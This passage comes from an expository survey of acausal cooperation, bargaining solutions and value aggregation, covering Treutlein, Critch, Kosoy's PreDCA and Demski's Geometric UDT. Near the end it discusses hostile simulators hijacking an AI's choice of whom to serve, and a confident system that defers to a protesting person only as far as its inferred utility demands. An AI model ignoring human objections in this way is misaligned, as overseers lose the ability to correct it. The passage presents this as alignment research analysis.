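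EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) u(t′→t),

where u(t′→t) is the utility that one agent of type t′ produces for one of type t, and the sum is over all types. The assumption about adding up excludes some values, such as wanting a high average level of happiness across the universe.

When there are many other agents, what an agent does for itself hardly matters. Suppose there are two equally common types of agent, and all agents make the same choice. Cooperating produces 2 for each type, while defecting produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. With one other agent, cooperating has an expected value of 4 and defecting 4.5. With ten others, cooperating has an expected value of 22 and defecting 18.

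Now let gardeners value gardens and librarians value libraries. Each gardener has enough energy to make 10 gardens or 30 libraries, and each librarian enough to make 10 libraries or 30 gardens. Perhaps each has already used the best local sites for its own favourite. Let s be a gardener's estimate of the share of gardeners in the universe. Without cooperation, it expects 10s gardens per agent. If every agent makes what the other type wants, it expects 30(1 − s). The same numbers apply to a librarian's estimate of the share of librarians:

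| Estimated share of own type | Without cooperation | If everyone makes the other good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 60% | 6 | 12 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |

The gain disappears at 75%. More generally, a type benefits if it expects to gain more from the other types' cooperation than it loses when all agents of its own type cooperate too. Both amounts depend on its beliefs about the shares.

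If gardeners and librarians each think that their own kind makes up at least three quarters of all agents, no exchange, even a partial one, can look good to both. This could easily happen, since being a gardener is some evidence that conditions favour gardeners. An imbalance that both types agree on does much less harm. Suppose everyone thinks 80% of agents are gardeners. Without cooperation there are 8 gardens and 2 libraries per agent. If librarians make only gardens and gardeners put a fraction x of their energy into libraries, there are 14 − 8x gardens and 24x libraries per agent. Both types gain if x is between 1/12 and 3/4.

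The speed at which the gain shrinks also depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. In Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources and each thinks its own type more common than the other type does. The table gives each type's gain as a percentage of what it would expect without cooperation. The last column assumes a billion units of resources:

| Estimated share of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
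|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the other type's estimated share, because as that share shrinks, each side expects to receive less and also gives less. The gain shrinks more slowly with logarithmic returns, because the first few resources spent on a neglected value do so much good.

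### One set of weights for everyone

The gardeners and librarians still have to settle on a value of x without talking. They could do this by all maximising the same weighted sum of the two utility functions. Treutlein proves that if utilities add up and agents can trade one good for the other smoothly, cooperators who maximise differently weighted sums won't reach a Pareto optimal outcome.

Suppose one agent values a garden as much as 2 libraries and another values it as much as 4. The first stops making gardens when one more would mean making 2 fewer libraries, and the second stops when one more would mean making 4 fewer. If the first then makes one more garden and the second makes one fewer, the number of gardens stays the same and there are 2 more libraries. Exchanges like this remain possible until both agents trade off the goods at the same rate. If the rate at which an agent can swap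 one good for the other changes abruptly, slightly different weights may lead to the same action and do no harm.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utility functions have arbitrary units, so one obvious idea is to put them on a common scale. Range normalisation sets the utility of each type's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. If 80% of agents are gardeners, the universe could contain at most 14 gardens or 26 libraries per agent. A gardener's energy is then worth 10/14 = 0.71 if used for gardens and 30/26 = 1.15 if used for libraries, so gardeners should make only libraries, and librarians only gardens. The result is 6 gardens per agent, fewer than the 8 the gardeners would have had by refusing to cooperate. Scaling the two functions to have equal variance over the four combinations of all-or-nothing choices leads to the same choices.

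Oesterheld rejects range normalisation for this sort of reason, giving the example of a millionaire who would have to spend half her money on a beggar's wishes. He considered variance normalisation more promising, since under certain assumptions it gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein argues that it also fails. In his example, one player has to give up 1 unit, with nothing in return, so that another gains 3. A procedure can treat everyone's units alike and still leave some parties worse off, which they have no reason to accept. Treutlein thinks this applies even to agents that choose a policy before learning much about their situation, because they too must expect to gain from the policy.

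Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. The Nash bargaining solution never leaves a party below its disagreement point, which in the simplest version is what that party gets when everyone serves only their own values. He weights each type's gain by how common the type is, so that splitting one type into two identical types doesn't change the result. In the example this gives x ≈ 0.22, with about 12.3 gardens and 5.2 libraries per agent. Counting each type once instead gives x ≈ 0.42, with 10.7 gardens and 10 libraries. The dispute about how to count copies therefore also arises when nobody can see the copies.

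Both outcomes correspond to counting a garden as worth exactly 3 libraries. A gardener who uses that weight is indifferent between the two goods, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much of each to make. Treutlein considers such ties unlikely in practice, because both parties would have to trade the goods off at exactly the same constant rate, as the gardeners do here.

### Why the Nash solution might stand out

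Agents that can't communicate need a focal point, an option that each chooses because it expects the others to choose it. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution is a good candidate because it is simple to state and follows from several sets of plausible conditions. It also results from a model in which parties take turns making offers, as the chance of a breakdown in each round becomes very small. Other thinkers looking for a fair rule may well have found it too.

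Treutlein thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less suitable than the Nash solution. Suppose three players can share a gain of 1 unit, and two of them have the same utility function, so anything one gets counts fully for the other. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives this pair 1/2, while Nash gives it 2/3, as if each player had a separate claim to a third. Treutlein counts this in Nash's favour, although the same feature rewards copying.

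The evidence that others would pick the Nash solution is weak. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers linking it to models of bargaining as for its rival, but he admits that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. Humans also wrote all of those papers, so they may not show what other kinds of agents would pick.

The Nash solution can also give some parties a reason to leave. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players could guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution for all three players gives them 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, although the third can do little for them. He proves that when utilities are additive, there is always some outcome that no group would want to leave, as long as outsiders respond with sensible compromises of their own rather than threats. But such an outcome may leave somebody worse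 off than if nobody had cooperated, which makes it harder to decide what the disagreement point should be.

Treutlein also asks whether evidential reasoners could settle on the Nash solution. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a shared belief about everyone's actions under which each action a player takes has the highest expected utility for that player, given that they take it. To avoid dividing by zero, the definition starts with beliefs that give every action some probability, then lets the probabilities of unused actions shrink towards zero.

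The Nash solution meets this condition, but so does every outcome that leaves each type at least as well off as if everyone served only their own values. In Treutlein's proof, the agents believe that if any of them acted differently, the rest would stop cooperating. That belief is consistent, but the theorem gives no reason to hold it. This result therefore has the same limit as the folk theorems for programs that read each other's code, with the added difficulty that these agents cannot check which programs the others are running.

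### Norms and shared contracts

Critch thinks agents should follow norms that almost everyone endorses rather than look for individual trading partners. Making something one distant party wants may earn that party's cooperation, but following a widely endorsed norm can earn the cooperation of everyone who endorses it. Agents can also influence the norms, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch calls this acausal normalcy because he expects the widely shared norms to look fairly ordinary.

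His main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means not entering someone's home, body or territory without consent. A rule against entering other people's houses uninvited seems more likely to occur to distant civilisations than a rule about current fashions. He compares the search for such norms to moral philosophy, and doesn't claim that agents would follow them automatically.

Critch argues that agents can agree on a norm by reasoning about each other, which avoids the endless chain of simulations inside simulations. He relies on Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement that everyone supports the norm, with □ again meaning "has a proof". The lemma states:

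if the axioms prove □(□x → x) → x, then they prove x.

The proof is short.

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well. So a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x, which means that □x implies □(□x → x).
2. The assumption says that □(□x → x) implies x. Therefore □x implies x.
3. The axioms have now proved □x → x, so they also prove □(□x → x).
4. By the assumption again, they prove x.

So if everyone supports the norm once they can prove that a proof of universal support would be correct, then everyone supports it. The same reasoning works for a silly norm. The lemma therefore explains how agents could reach agreement without simulation, but the case for respecting boundaries needs other arguments. An agent that was sure nobody could rival its power would also have less reason to care about others' boundaries.

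Vladimir Nesov, who writes about updateless decision theory, proposes that agents coordinate through contracts, which are small computations that several agents each let control part of their behaviour. In the example, every gardener and librarian might let one short program decide how to use a tenth of their energy. The program takes an agent's type as input and returns what that agent should make. Because they all use the same program, it can choose one policy for all of them, and nobody has to simulate an entire gardener or librarian.

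The gardener can't know whether distant librarians have given the program any control. Nesov argues that the program should take this into account itself. It can estimate how many agents of each kind would adopt it, without using any one agent's private knowledge, and tell its users to cooperate only if there are enough. This simplifies the problem, since the program needs facts about classes of agents rather than individuals. But the gardener still has to decide whether to hand over its energy, and that depends on whether others who think about contracts would choose the same one. Nesov suggests giving some influence to many contracts at once, which would reduce the loss from a wrong guess.

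### Weak links and negative links

Most agents in a large universe are nothing like copies of one another, so the dependence between any two agents' choices may be tiny. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, cooperating was worthwhile only if it raised the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. Oesterheld replies that the large number of agents makes up for the weak dependence. If an agent's cooperation raises each of a billion others' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

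The reply works for the gardeners, on one condition. Suppose half of the billion others are librarians. A gardener that cooperates should expect 5 million more librarians to cooperate, adding 150 million gardens, and 5 million more gardeners to cooperate, removing 50 million. The 10 gardens it gives up are trivial by comparison. If the link were ten times weaker, the gain and the loss would both be ten times smaller, and cooperating would still be right.

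But if the gardener's choice shifts other gardeners by 1% and librarians by only 0.3%, cooperating adds 45 million gardens and removes 50 million. So a weak link is harmless if it is equally weak for everyone, but cooperation can be a mistake when the link is mostly with one's own type. Treutlein's treatment of doubtful similarity has the same consequence, since an agent that isn't sure whether another type reasons as it does can count that type as less common.

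The link could also be negative, so that helping makes it less likely that others help. Oesterheld finds this implausible for most agents, because if we learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. Negative dependence is also limited mathematically. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so three agents can't all be opposites. Covariance measures how far two agents' choices vary together. For n agents that each either cooperate or not, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but never below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is about −0.00000025 for a million agents. Dependence in a large group therefore can't be strongly negative on average, although one unusual agent could still be an exception.

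An agent also could not profit by rewriting itself to do the opposite of what the others do. It would then have to cooperate whenever they defect, and if it always defects instead, its choice isn't linked to theirs at all.

### Unknown values and the choice of reference class

A gardener that makes libraries has wasted its energy if nobody wants libraries. With equal shares and equal uncertainty about what the other type wants, a full exchange is worth making only if each agent is more than one third confident that it has made what the other type wants. Oesterheld accepts that agents can get only weak evidence about the values of distant agents. He suggests favouring goals that many value systems share and giving less weight to values whose content is very uncertain. Where two groups of similar size want opposite things, neither should spend anything on the dispute. This advice is sensible,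 but it replaces specific trades with something closer to Critch's general norms. Agents that care only about their own region are excluded, because nobody else can help them.

Treutlein's model is more vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that all the agents start with the same prior over types and that they all know this. He calls these assumptions unrealistic for humans and says relaxing them could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis.

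The hardest problem is deciding which agents count as similar. If only near-copies count, they probably share the agent's values, which leaves nothing to trade. Oesterheld answers that agents with very different goals can make decisions in the same way, so an agent's choice may well be linked to the choices of agents who want other things. His rule for finding the link is to look at the reasons for the choice. If an agent cooperates because of superrationality, its choice is evidence only about others who accept superrationality. The rule also stops a player called Dennis from declaring that everyone except people called Dennis should cooperate. His reason for the exemption is that he wants more for himself, and a player called Dana who reasons in the same way will exempt people called Dana.

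The rule doesn't specify how precisely to describe the reasons. "I look for gains from trade" may link the gardener to a great many agents, but it doesn't determine how much energy any of them will spend on gardens. "I use the Nash solution and weight each type by how common it is" does determine that, but perhaps few others reason exactly this way. Treutlein lists the right reference class as an open question, along with whether an agent that picks the Nash solution may infer that others pick it too.

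## Combining the values of the agents that are found

Two tenants of the building, Alice and Bob, could stop negotiating over electricity and install one controller to allocate it for both. This would replace bargaining, in which each party acts for itself and can refuse a deal, with aggregation, in which one agent acts for everyone. That agent needs a single objective that combines their utility functions. Alice and Bob may still bargain over the objective before they switch the controller on, but afterwards it can allocate electricity without their consent.

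Mistakes about the parties are harder to notice when the parties have no veto. A bargainer often finds out that it has misread its rival's aims when the rival says no, but a controller that has misread Alice's aims may carry out the wrong plan because she can't reject it.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the combined objective has to be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions if four conditions hold:

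- Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- The group's ranking also follows expected utility.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, the group's ranking treats them as equal.

If two prospects give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the fourth condition the group's score for a prospect can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and by the second condition the group's score is halfway too. The same reasoning works for coins with any bias, and a rule that always preserves such averages must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. If the group must also prefer any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights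 can all be positive.

The second condition is the most disputed. If only one tenant can have a machine, equal weights make giving it to Alice outright exactly as good as tossing a coin for it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, so a group may have good reason to depart from expected utility.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. If Alice and Bob each value every unit of electricity equally, equal weights make every division of 10 units equally good, but a weight of 0.51 for Alice gives her all 10.

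### When the parties disagree about the facts

People who build a machine together often disagree about how the world works, so the third condition often fails. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what replaces Harsanyi's sum for two players with different beliefs. Critch assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs and sees no reason to change their own.

Critch proves that if a policy is Pareto optimal when each player judges it by their own beliefs, it maximises

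w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability that player 1 gave to those observations in advance, given the machine's actions, and E₁ is an expectation by player 1's beliefs. If the players share their beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's formula.

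Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3. If it rains, multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave rain yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Bob. Dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but these weights also determine how much each person's utility function counts, so the machine gives more weight to the better forecaster's wishes as well as to their forecasts.

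Letting observations change the weight a machine gives each player's values amounts to a bet between the players, which makes it fairer than it looks. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake, and a whole cake is worth 30 to either player, half a cake 20 and none 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. No machine that keeps the weights fixed can give both players as much.

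The players can't both be right, though. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each will average 15 from the bet, which is less than they would get by splitting the cake. The policy is Pareto optimal only by the players' own beliefs, so its appeal depends on a disagreement that more evidence might have removed. Critch's assumption that they have already reached a settled disagreement therefore matters.

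He also suggests, more speculatively, that the weights behave as if some hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are correct. A person who was implicitly compromising between several outlooks might therefore feel, when the weights shifted, that they had discovered the answer to a moral question.

The result makes recognition harder, because the controller needs to know what each party believes as well as what it wants, and it may not be able to tell these apart from behaviour. Someone who pays extra for electricity on rainy days may expect a lot of rain, or may have more use for power when it rains. But Critch's formula depends on probability and utility only through their product, so both explanations lead to the same policy once the weights are adjusted to match.

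Critch says that Pareto optimality isn't enough to make an agreement fair, since serving player 1 and ignoring player 2 is also Pareto optimal. A given pair of weights may also allow outcomes that leave a player below their disagreement point. When several outcomes tie, as all divisions of the 10 units do at equal weights, the weights don't determine which one the players agreed on. Critch suggests breaking such ties by altering the utility functions very slightly.

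### PreDCA

Alice and Bob told the controller whom to serve. Kosoy's PreDCA is the most explicit attempt to have an agent work this out for itself. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and she proposed it as a way to make an AI system pursue human values. The system begins with a range of hypotheses about the universe and takes each through the following steps:

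1. List the programs that run, using Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform.
2. Find which of those programs are agents, and which of the agents are precursors of the system.
3. Classify the precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant.
4. Discard the hypothesis if it contains a malign precursor.
5. Infer the utility functions of the benign precursors and combine them.

The system then combines the results from the remaining hypotheses and acts on them.

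An agent H is a precursor of a system G under a hypothesis if there is some policy that would have kept G's source code from running had H followed it. The electrician who installed the controller is a precursor because she could have left it in its box, and so is a passer-by who could have cut the cable that morning.

The definition excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the system does. The system therefore can't make its task easier by creating people who are easy to please. Altering existing people doesn't help either, because the system serves them as they were before it altered them.

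Steps 3 and 4 deal with the danger that the system might start serving somebody who is simulating its world to influence it. If the system takes that hypothesis seriously, it would treat the simulators as precursors, because they could have decided not to run the simulation. Kosoy wants a classifier that treats humans as benign, and animals and earlier AI systems as irrelevant. It should recognise most hostile simulation hypotheses because they contain at least one precursor of some other kind. Its evidence could include each agent's intelligence score and use of computing resources, and a rough model of the human brain.

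Kosoy leaves the method of combination open. The system could put the utility functions from different hypotheses on a common scale and add them up. Or it could compare policies by a vote in which each hypothesis has a weight equal to its prior probability. It would then choose a maximal lottery, meaning it would pick a policy at random, using probabilities that no alternative would beat in an average vote. Voting needs no common scale, but it ignores how strongly anyone prefers one policy to another.

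She expects the inferred utility functions to be somewhat ambiguous because people aren't perfect agents. She suspects that an arbitrary or cautious choice among the candidates would be good enough. That seems optimistic for people whose mistakes are systematic, since the candidates may lead to quite different actions.

### Finding the user

Almost everyone who lived before the system was built might have been able to prevent it, so the benign precursors could include every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. Kosoy suggests a further test for picking out the user, based on who can affect whom.

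To test whether agent G affects agent H, imagine that G acts at random for a while, and measure the mutual information between G's actions and what H then observes. For an action x and an observation y, this is

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Suppose the controller displays one of four symbols, each equally likely. Alice reads the screen and learns which symbol it was, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Bob sees only a lamp that lights up for two of the four symbols, so he gets 1 bit, and a stranger in another city gets none.

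Kosoy also requires that the system can affect the agent and that the agent can then affect the system by some later time t. The user is roughly the precursor who completes this loop soonest. If Alice answers messages within two seconds and Bob reads a log every evening, only Alice qualifies when t is ten seconds.

The two directions aren't equally easy to measure. Alice can see every symbol on the screen, but a camera picks up only a little of what happens in her nervous system. Kosoy proposes fixing t at a value where only the user should qualify, and then choosing the agent that passes the strictest requirement on mutual information.

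The other steps are still needed alongside the test. Without the precursor requirement, the system could build a new agent, put it in front of the screen and serve that instead. A hostile simulator might also arrange a world in which it occupied the user's position. A more ordinary risk in the building is that the rival program could answer the controller in a millisecond and beat Alice on speed. If the rival could also have kept the controller from starting, only the classifier would stop the controller from choosing it.

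### When the precursor had no choice

Kosoy's first worry about PreDCA is that its definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. One possible gap concerns the agent's creator, the most obvious precursor.

Counterfactuals in infra-Bayesian physicalism keep only the weightings that fit the supposition, so they work only if the hypothesis leaves the program's behaviour open. If a hypothesis already implies that the electrician installs the controller, supposing that she doesn't removes every weighting except the one that is zero everywhere. We then have no basis for concluding that the controller wouldn't have run, so the test fails to identify her as a precursor.

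A hypothesis that leaves the electrician's choice completely open causes a different problem. The system judges its plans by the worst case, which now includes never having existed, whatever it does. This caps its utility, which could make the hypothesis count as effectively refuted. Kosoy notes that the problem disappears if the electrician's decision depended on what she expected the controller to do.

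Kosoy's repair is to examine less specific versions of the hypothesis as well. "The electrician installs the controller at nine" has a coarser version in which the electrician may or may not install it, and that version is probably not much harder to describe. Kosoy applies the counterfactual to all the coarser versions in the system's prior together and rescales what is left. She calls the original method a hard counterfactual and this one a soft counterfactual. The repair is plausible, but it makes the list of precursors depend on which coarser descriptions are simple.

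Her second worry is whether anyone can build a good enough classifier. She has no concrete plan for one, because building it requires knowledge from outside computer science.

### One user instead of many

Kosoy's revised proposal, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), avoids much of this. She called it physicalist superimitation and has since renamed it computational superimitation. Superimitation means inferring another agent's goals from its policy and then pursuing them much better than that agent could. The proposal is still informal.

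The system now serves a single user, whom it identifies by how closely the two influenced each other early in the system's history. It discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. Under each remaining hypothesis, it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using each user's utility function only to evaluate outcomes under their own hypothesis. It imitates the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no reason to change what they want.

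Kosoy drops the classifier for malign precursors and relies instead on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. A simulation good enough to fool the controller indefinitely would have to model Alice in detail. Alice should then take the simulation hypothesis as seriously as the controller does, and the controller would still identify her as the user. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a crude imitation of Alice might be enough to fool the controller. Kosoy answers that the test for agents could accept crude simulations too.

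Choosing one user simplifies the theory by avoiding the problem that Harsanyi and Critch address. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader. Taken literally, the basic version would make a controller discard the true hypothesis if Alice and Bob stood at the screen together, because that hypothesis would contain two users. Kosoy also warns that the room must contain no other agents and that the threshold for counting as an agent must be right. She compares the risk to *The Fly*, a film in which a machine merges a scientist with an insect he hadn't noticed.

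As an optional last step, the system can infer each possible user's beliefs as well as their utility function, and then apply the Nash bargaining solution to all the possible users. The policy it had already chosen is the disagreement point. At most one of these users is real, but each may care about what the system would do if another hypothesis were true, so they can have something to trade.

### Hypotheses as bargaining parties

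Abram Demski reached a similar idea from a problem with updateless agents, whose starting beliefs (their prior) may leave out possibilities they have never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that such an agent should revise its prior whenever it thinks of a new possibility, then follow the policy it now thinks it should have committed to at the start. An agent committed to refusing every demand for 8 units might reconsider when it first realises that some machines need 8 units to run. Being told that a particular machine needs 8 would be ordinary evidence, which wouldn't change the prior. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that others might exploit an open-minded agent by choosing which possibilities to bring to its attention.

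Demski argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that updateless agents have trouble learning even about possibilities they have considered. His example is a perfect predictor who tosses a coin once. After tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid after tails. An updateless agent pays because the policy has a positive expected payoff before the toss. If the predictor returns every week and refers to the same toss, the agent keeps paying forever, even after learning that the coin landed tails.

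If the two outcomes of the toss were parties to a bargain, the agent might pay only sometimes. Demski works out the case of five requests to an agent that starts with $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes:

| Requests it agrees to | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
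| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, but this result depends on a disagreement point of $0 in both outcomes. If disagreement meant keeping the original $500, paying would only make the agent worse off after tails, and there would be no deal. Demski grants that the paying side gains nothing from such a bargain, and imagines the payments as part of a larger agreement.

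*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. In its example, a powerful AI system doesn't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and will soon learn which is true. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The system should obviously find out first and then make whichever one humans value.

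The obvious answer changes if the values are what Demski calls nosy, meaning that they also cover what the system would have done had the other hypothesis been true. The table gives the expected utility of each policy:

| Policy | Ordinary values | Nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

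With nosy values, an ordinary updateless system makes rainbows whatever it learns. If humans value puppies, the system knows this but still gives them nothing they want.

Geometric UDT starts from a policy π₀ that learns and acts on what it has learned. It then chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses h, of

EU_h(π) − EU_h(π₀),

where EU_h is expected utility according to hypothesis h. This is the Nash bargaining solution, with π₀ as the disagreement point. In the example, π₀ scores 90 by the puppy hypothesis and 100 by the rainbow hypothesis. More of one means less of the other, so no policy improves on both and the system makes what humans turn out to value. Now suppose the puppy world could produce rainbows worth 200, and the rainbow world puppies worth 270. The system would then swap them, which raises the scores to 270 and 200.

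Because the result is Pareto optimal, it also maximises a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The bargain determines the weights, so they may differ from the probabilities. In the first version, puppies and rainbows tie when the puppy hypothesis has a weight of 10/19 instead of 1/2.

One commenter objected that always making rainbows is correct if the values really are nosy, since rainbows are worth more and, under both hypotheses, their value doesn't depend on which world they are in. Demski replied that this would be right if people had mixed preferences, half for each. He is considering people who have one set of true values but don't know which, and he says his rule is better by those values, whatever they are. The rule does guarantee at least as much as π₀ under every hypothesis. But if the true values favour rainbows, always making rainbows is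 worth 200 and his rule gets 100. The dispute is therefore about whether to give up some expected value for protection against getting nothing, and the protection seems worth having when so much depends on one system.

The formula also needs a restriction because, as a commenter pointed out, two losses multiply to a positive number. A policy that makes neither puppies nor rainbows changes the scores by −90 and −100. Their product is 9,000, which is higher than the 0 from the sensible policy. Nash's original theory avoids this problem by considering only policies that leave no hypothesis below its disagreement point, and the same restriction works here.

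Demski himself raises a deeper problem, which is that some hypotheses may be exactly opposed. If puppies are good under one hypothesis and equally bad under another, no policy can be an improvement under both, so the product is zero even for a change that would be better under every other hypothesis. A very broad set of hypotheses may contain the exact opposite of each one, and then every policy is Pareto optimal. He suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for some winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values, though someone would still have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

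### How recognition errors enter the objective

A controller that combines utility functions carries over every error it made in finding them. Suppose Alice, Bob and a third tenant, Carol, share 12 units, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their share. A weighted sum then gives shares proportional to the weights:

| What the controller gets wrong | Alice | Bob | Carol | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
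| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| It overlooks Carol | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| It counts a timer as a fourth party | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It makes Alice's utility three times too large | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| It reverses Alice's utility | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last error is worse than overlooking Alice. Either error would leave her with nothing, but a controller that has her utility function backwards would also spend resources to stop her getting electricity anywhere else.

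The effect of an error about an agent's beliefs can grow over time. In the example of Alice and Bob's forecasts, suppose the controller records Alice's probability of rain as 0.3, the same as Bob's, when it is really 0.9. After ten rainy days with the same forecasts, Critch's rule would give Alice a weight above 0.9999 if it used her true forecasts, but the mistaken controller would still give her 0.5.

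In PreDCA, misclassifying an agent can make the system discard a whole hypothesis. Suppose the system gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and two false ones 0.3 and 0.1. If it mistakes one human precursor for a malign agent, it discards the true hypothesis, and the false ones rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If it mistakes a hostile simulator for a benign agent, it keeps the simulator among the agents whose wishes it serves.

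False parties also affect sums and products differently. If the controller imagines a party whose utility function is the reverse of Alice's, the two cancel in an equally weighted sum, and the controller acts as if Alice didn't exist. The Nash product stays at zero whatever the controller does, so the controller has no reason to leave the disagreement point. A false party that gains nothing from any policy also keeps the product at zero, but only adds a constant to the sum. A sum is therefore safer when the list may include things that aren't agents, although it doesn't guarantee any real party a minimum.

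Kosoy's third weakness of PreDCA is that once the system is confident it has found and classified its precursors correctly, it will defer to people only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires. Carol may protest when her power goes off, but a controller that is already sure of its list has no reason beyond that utility function to defer to her. Kosoy thinks good enough tools for interpreting the system's reasoning would reduce the danger, because people could check whom it had identified before relying on it.
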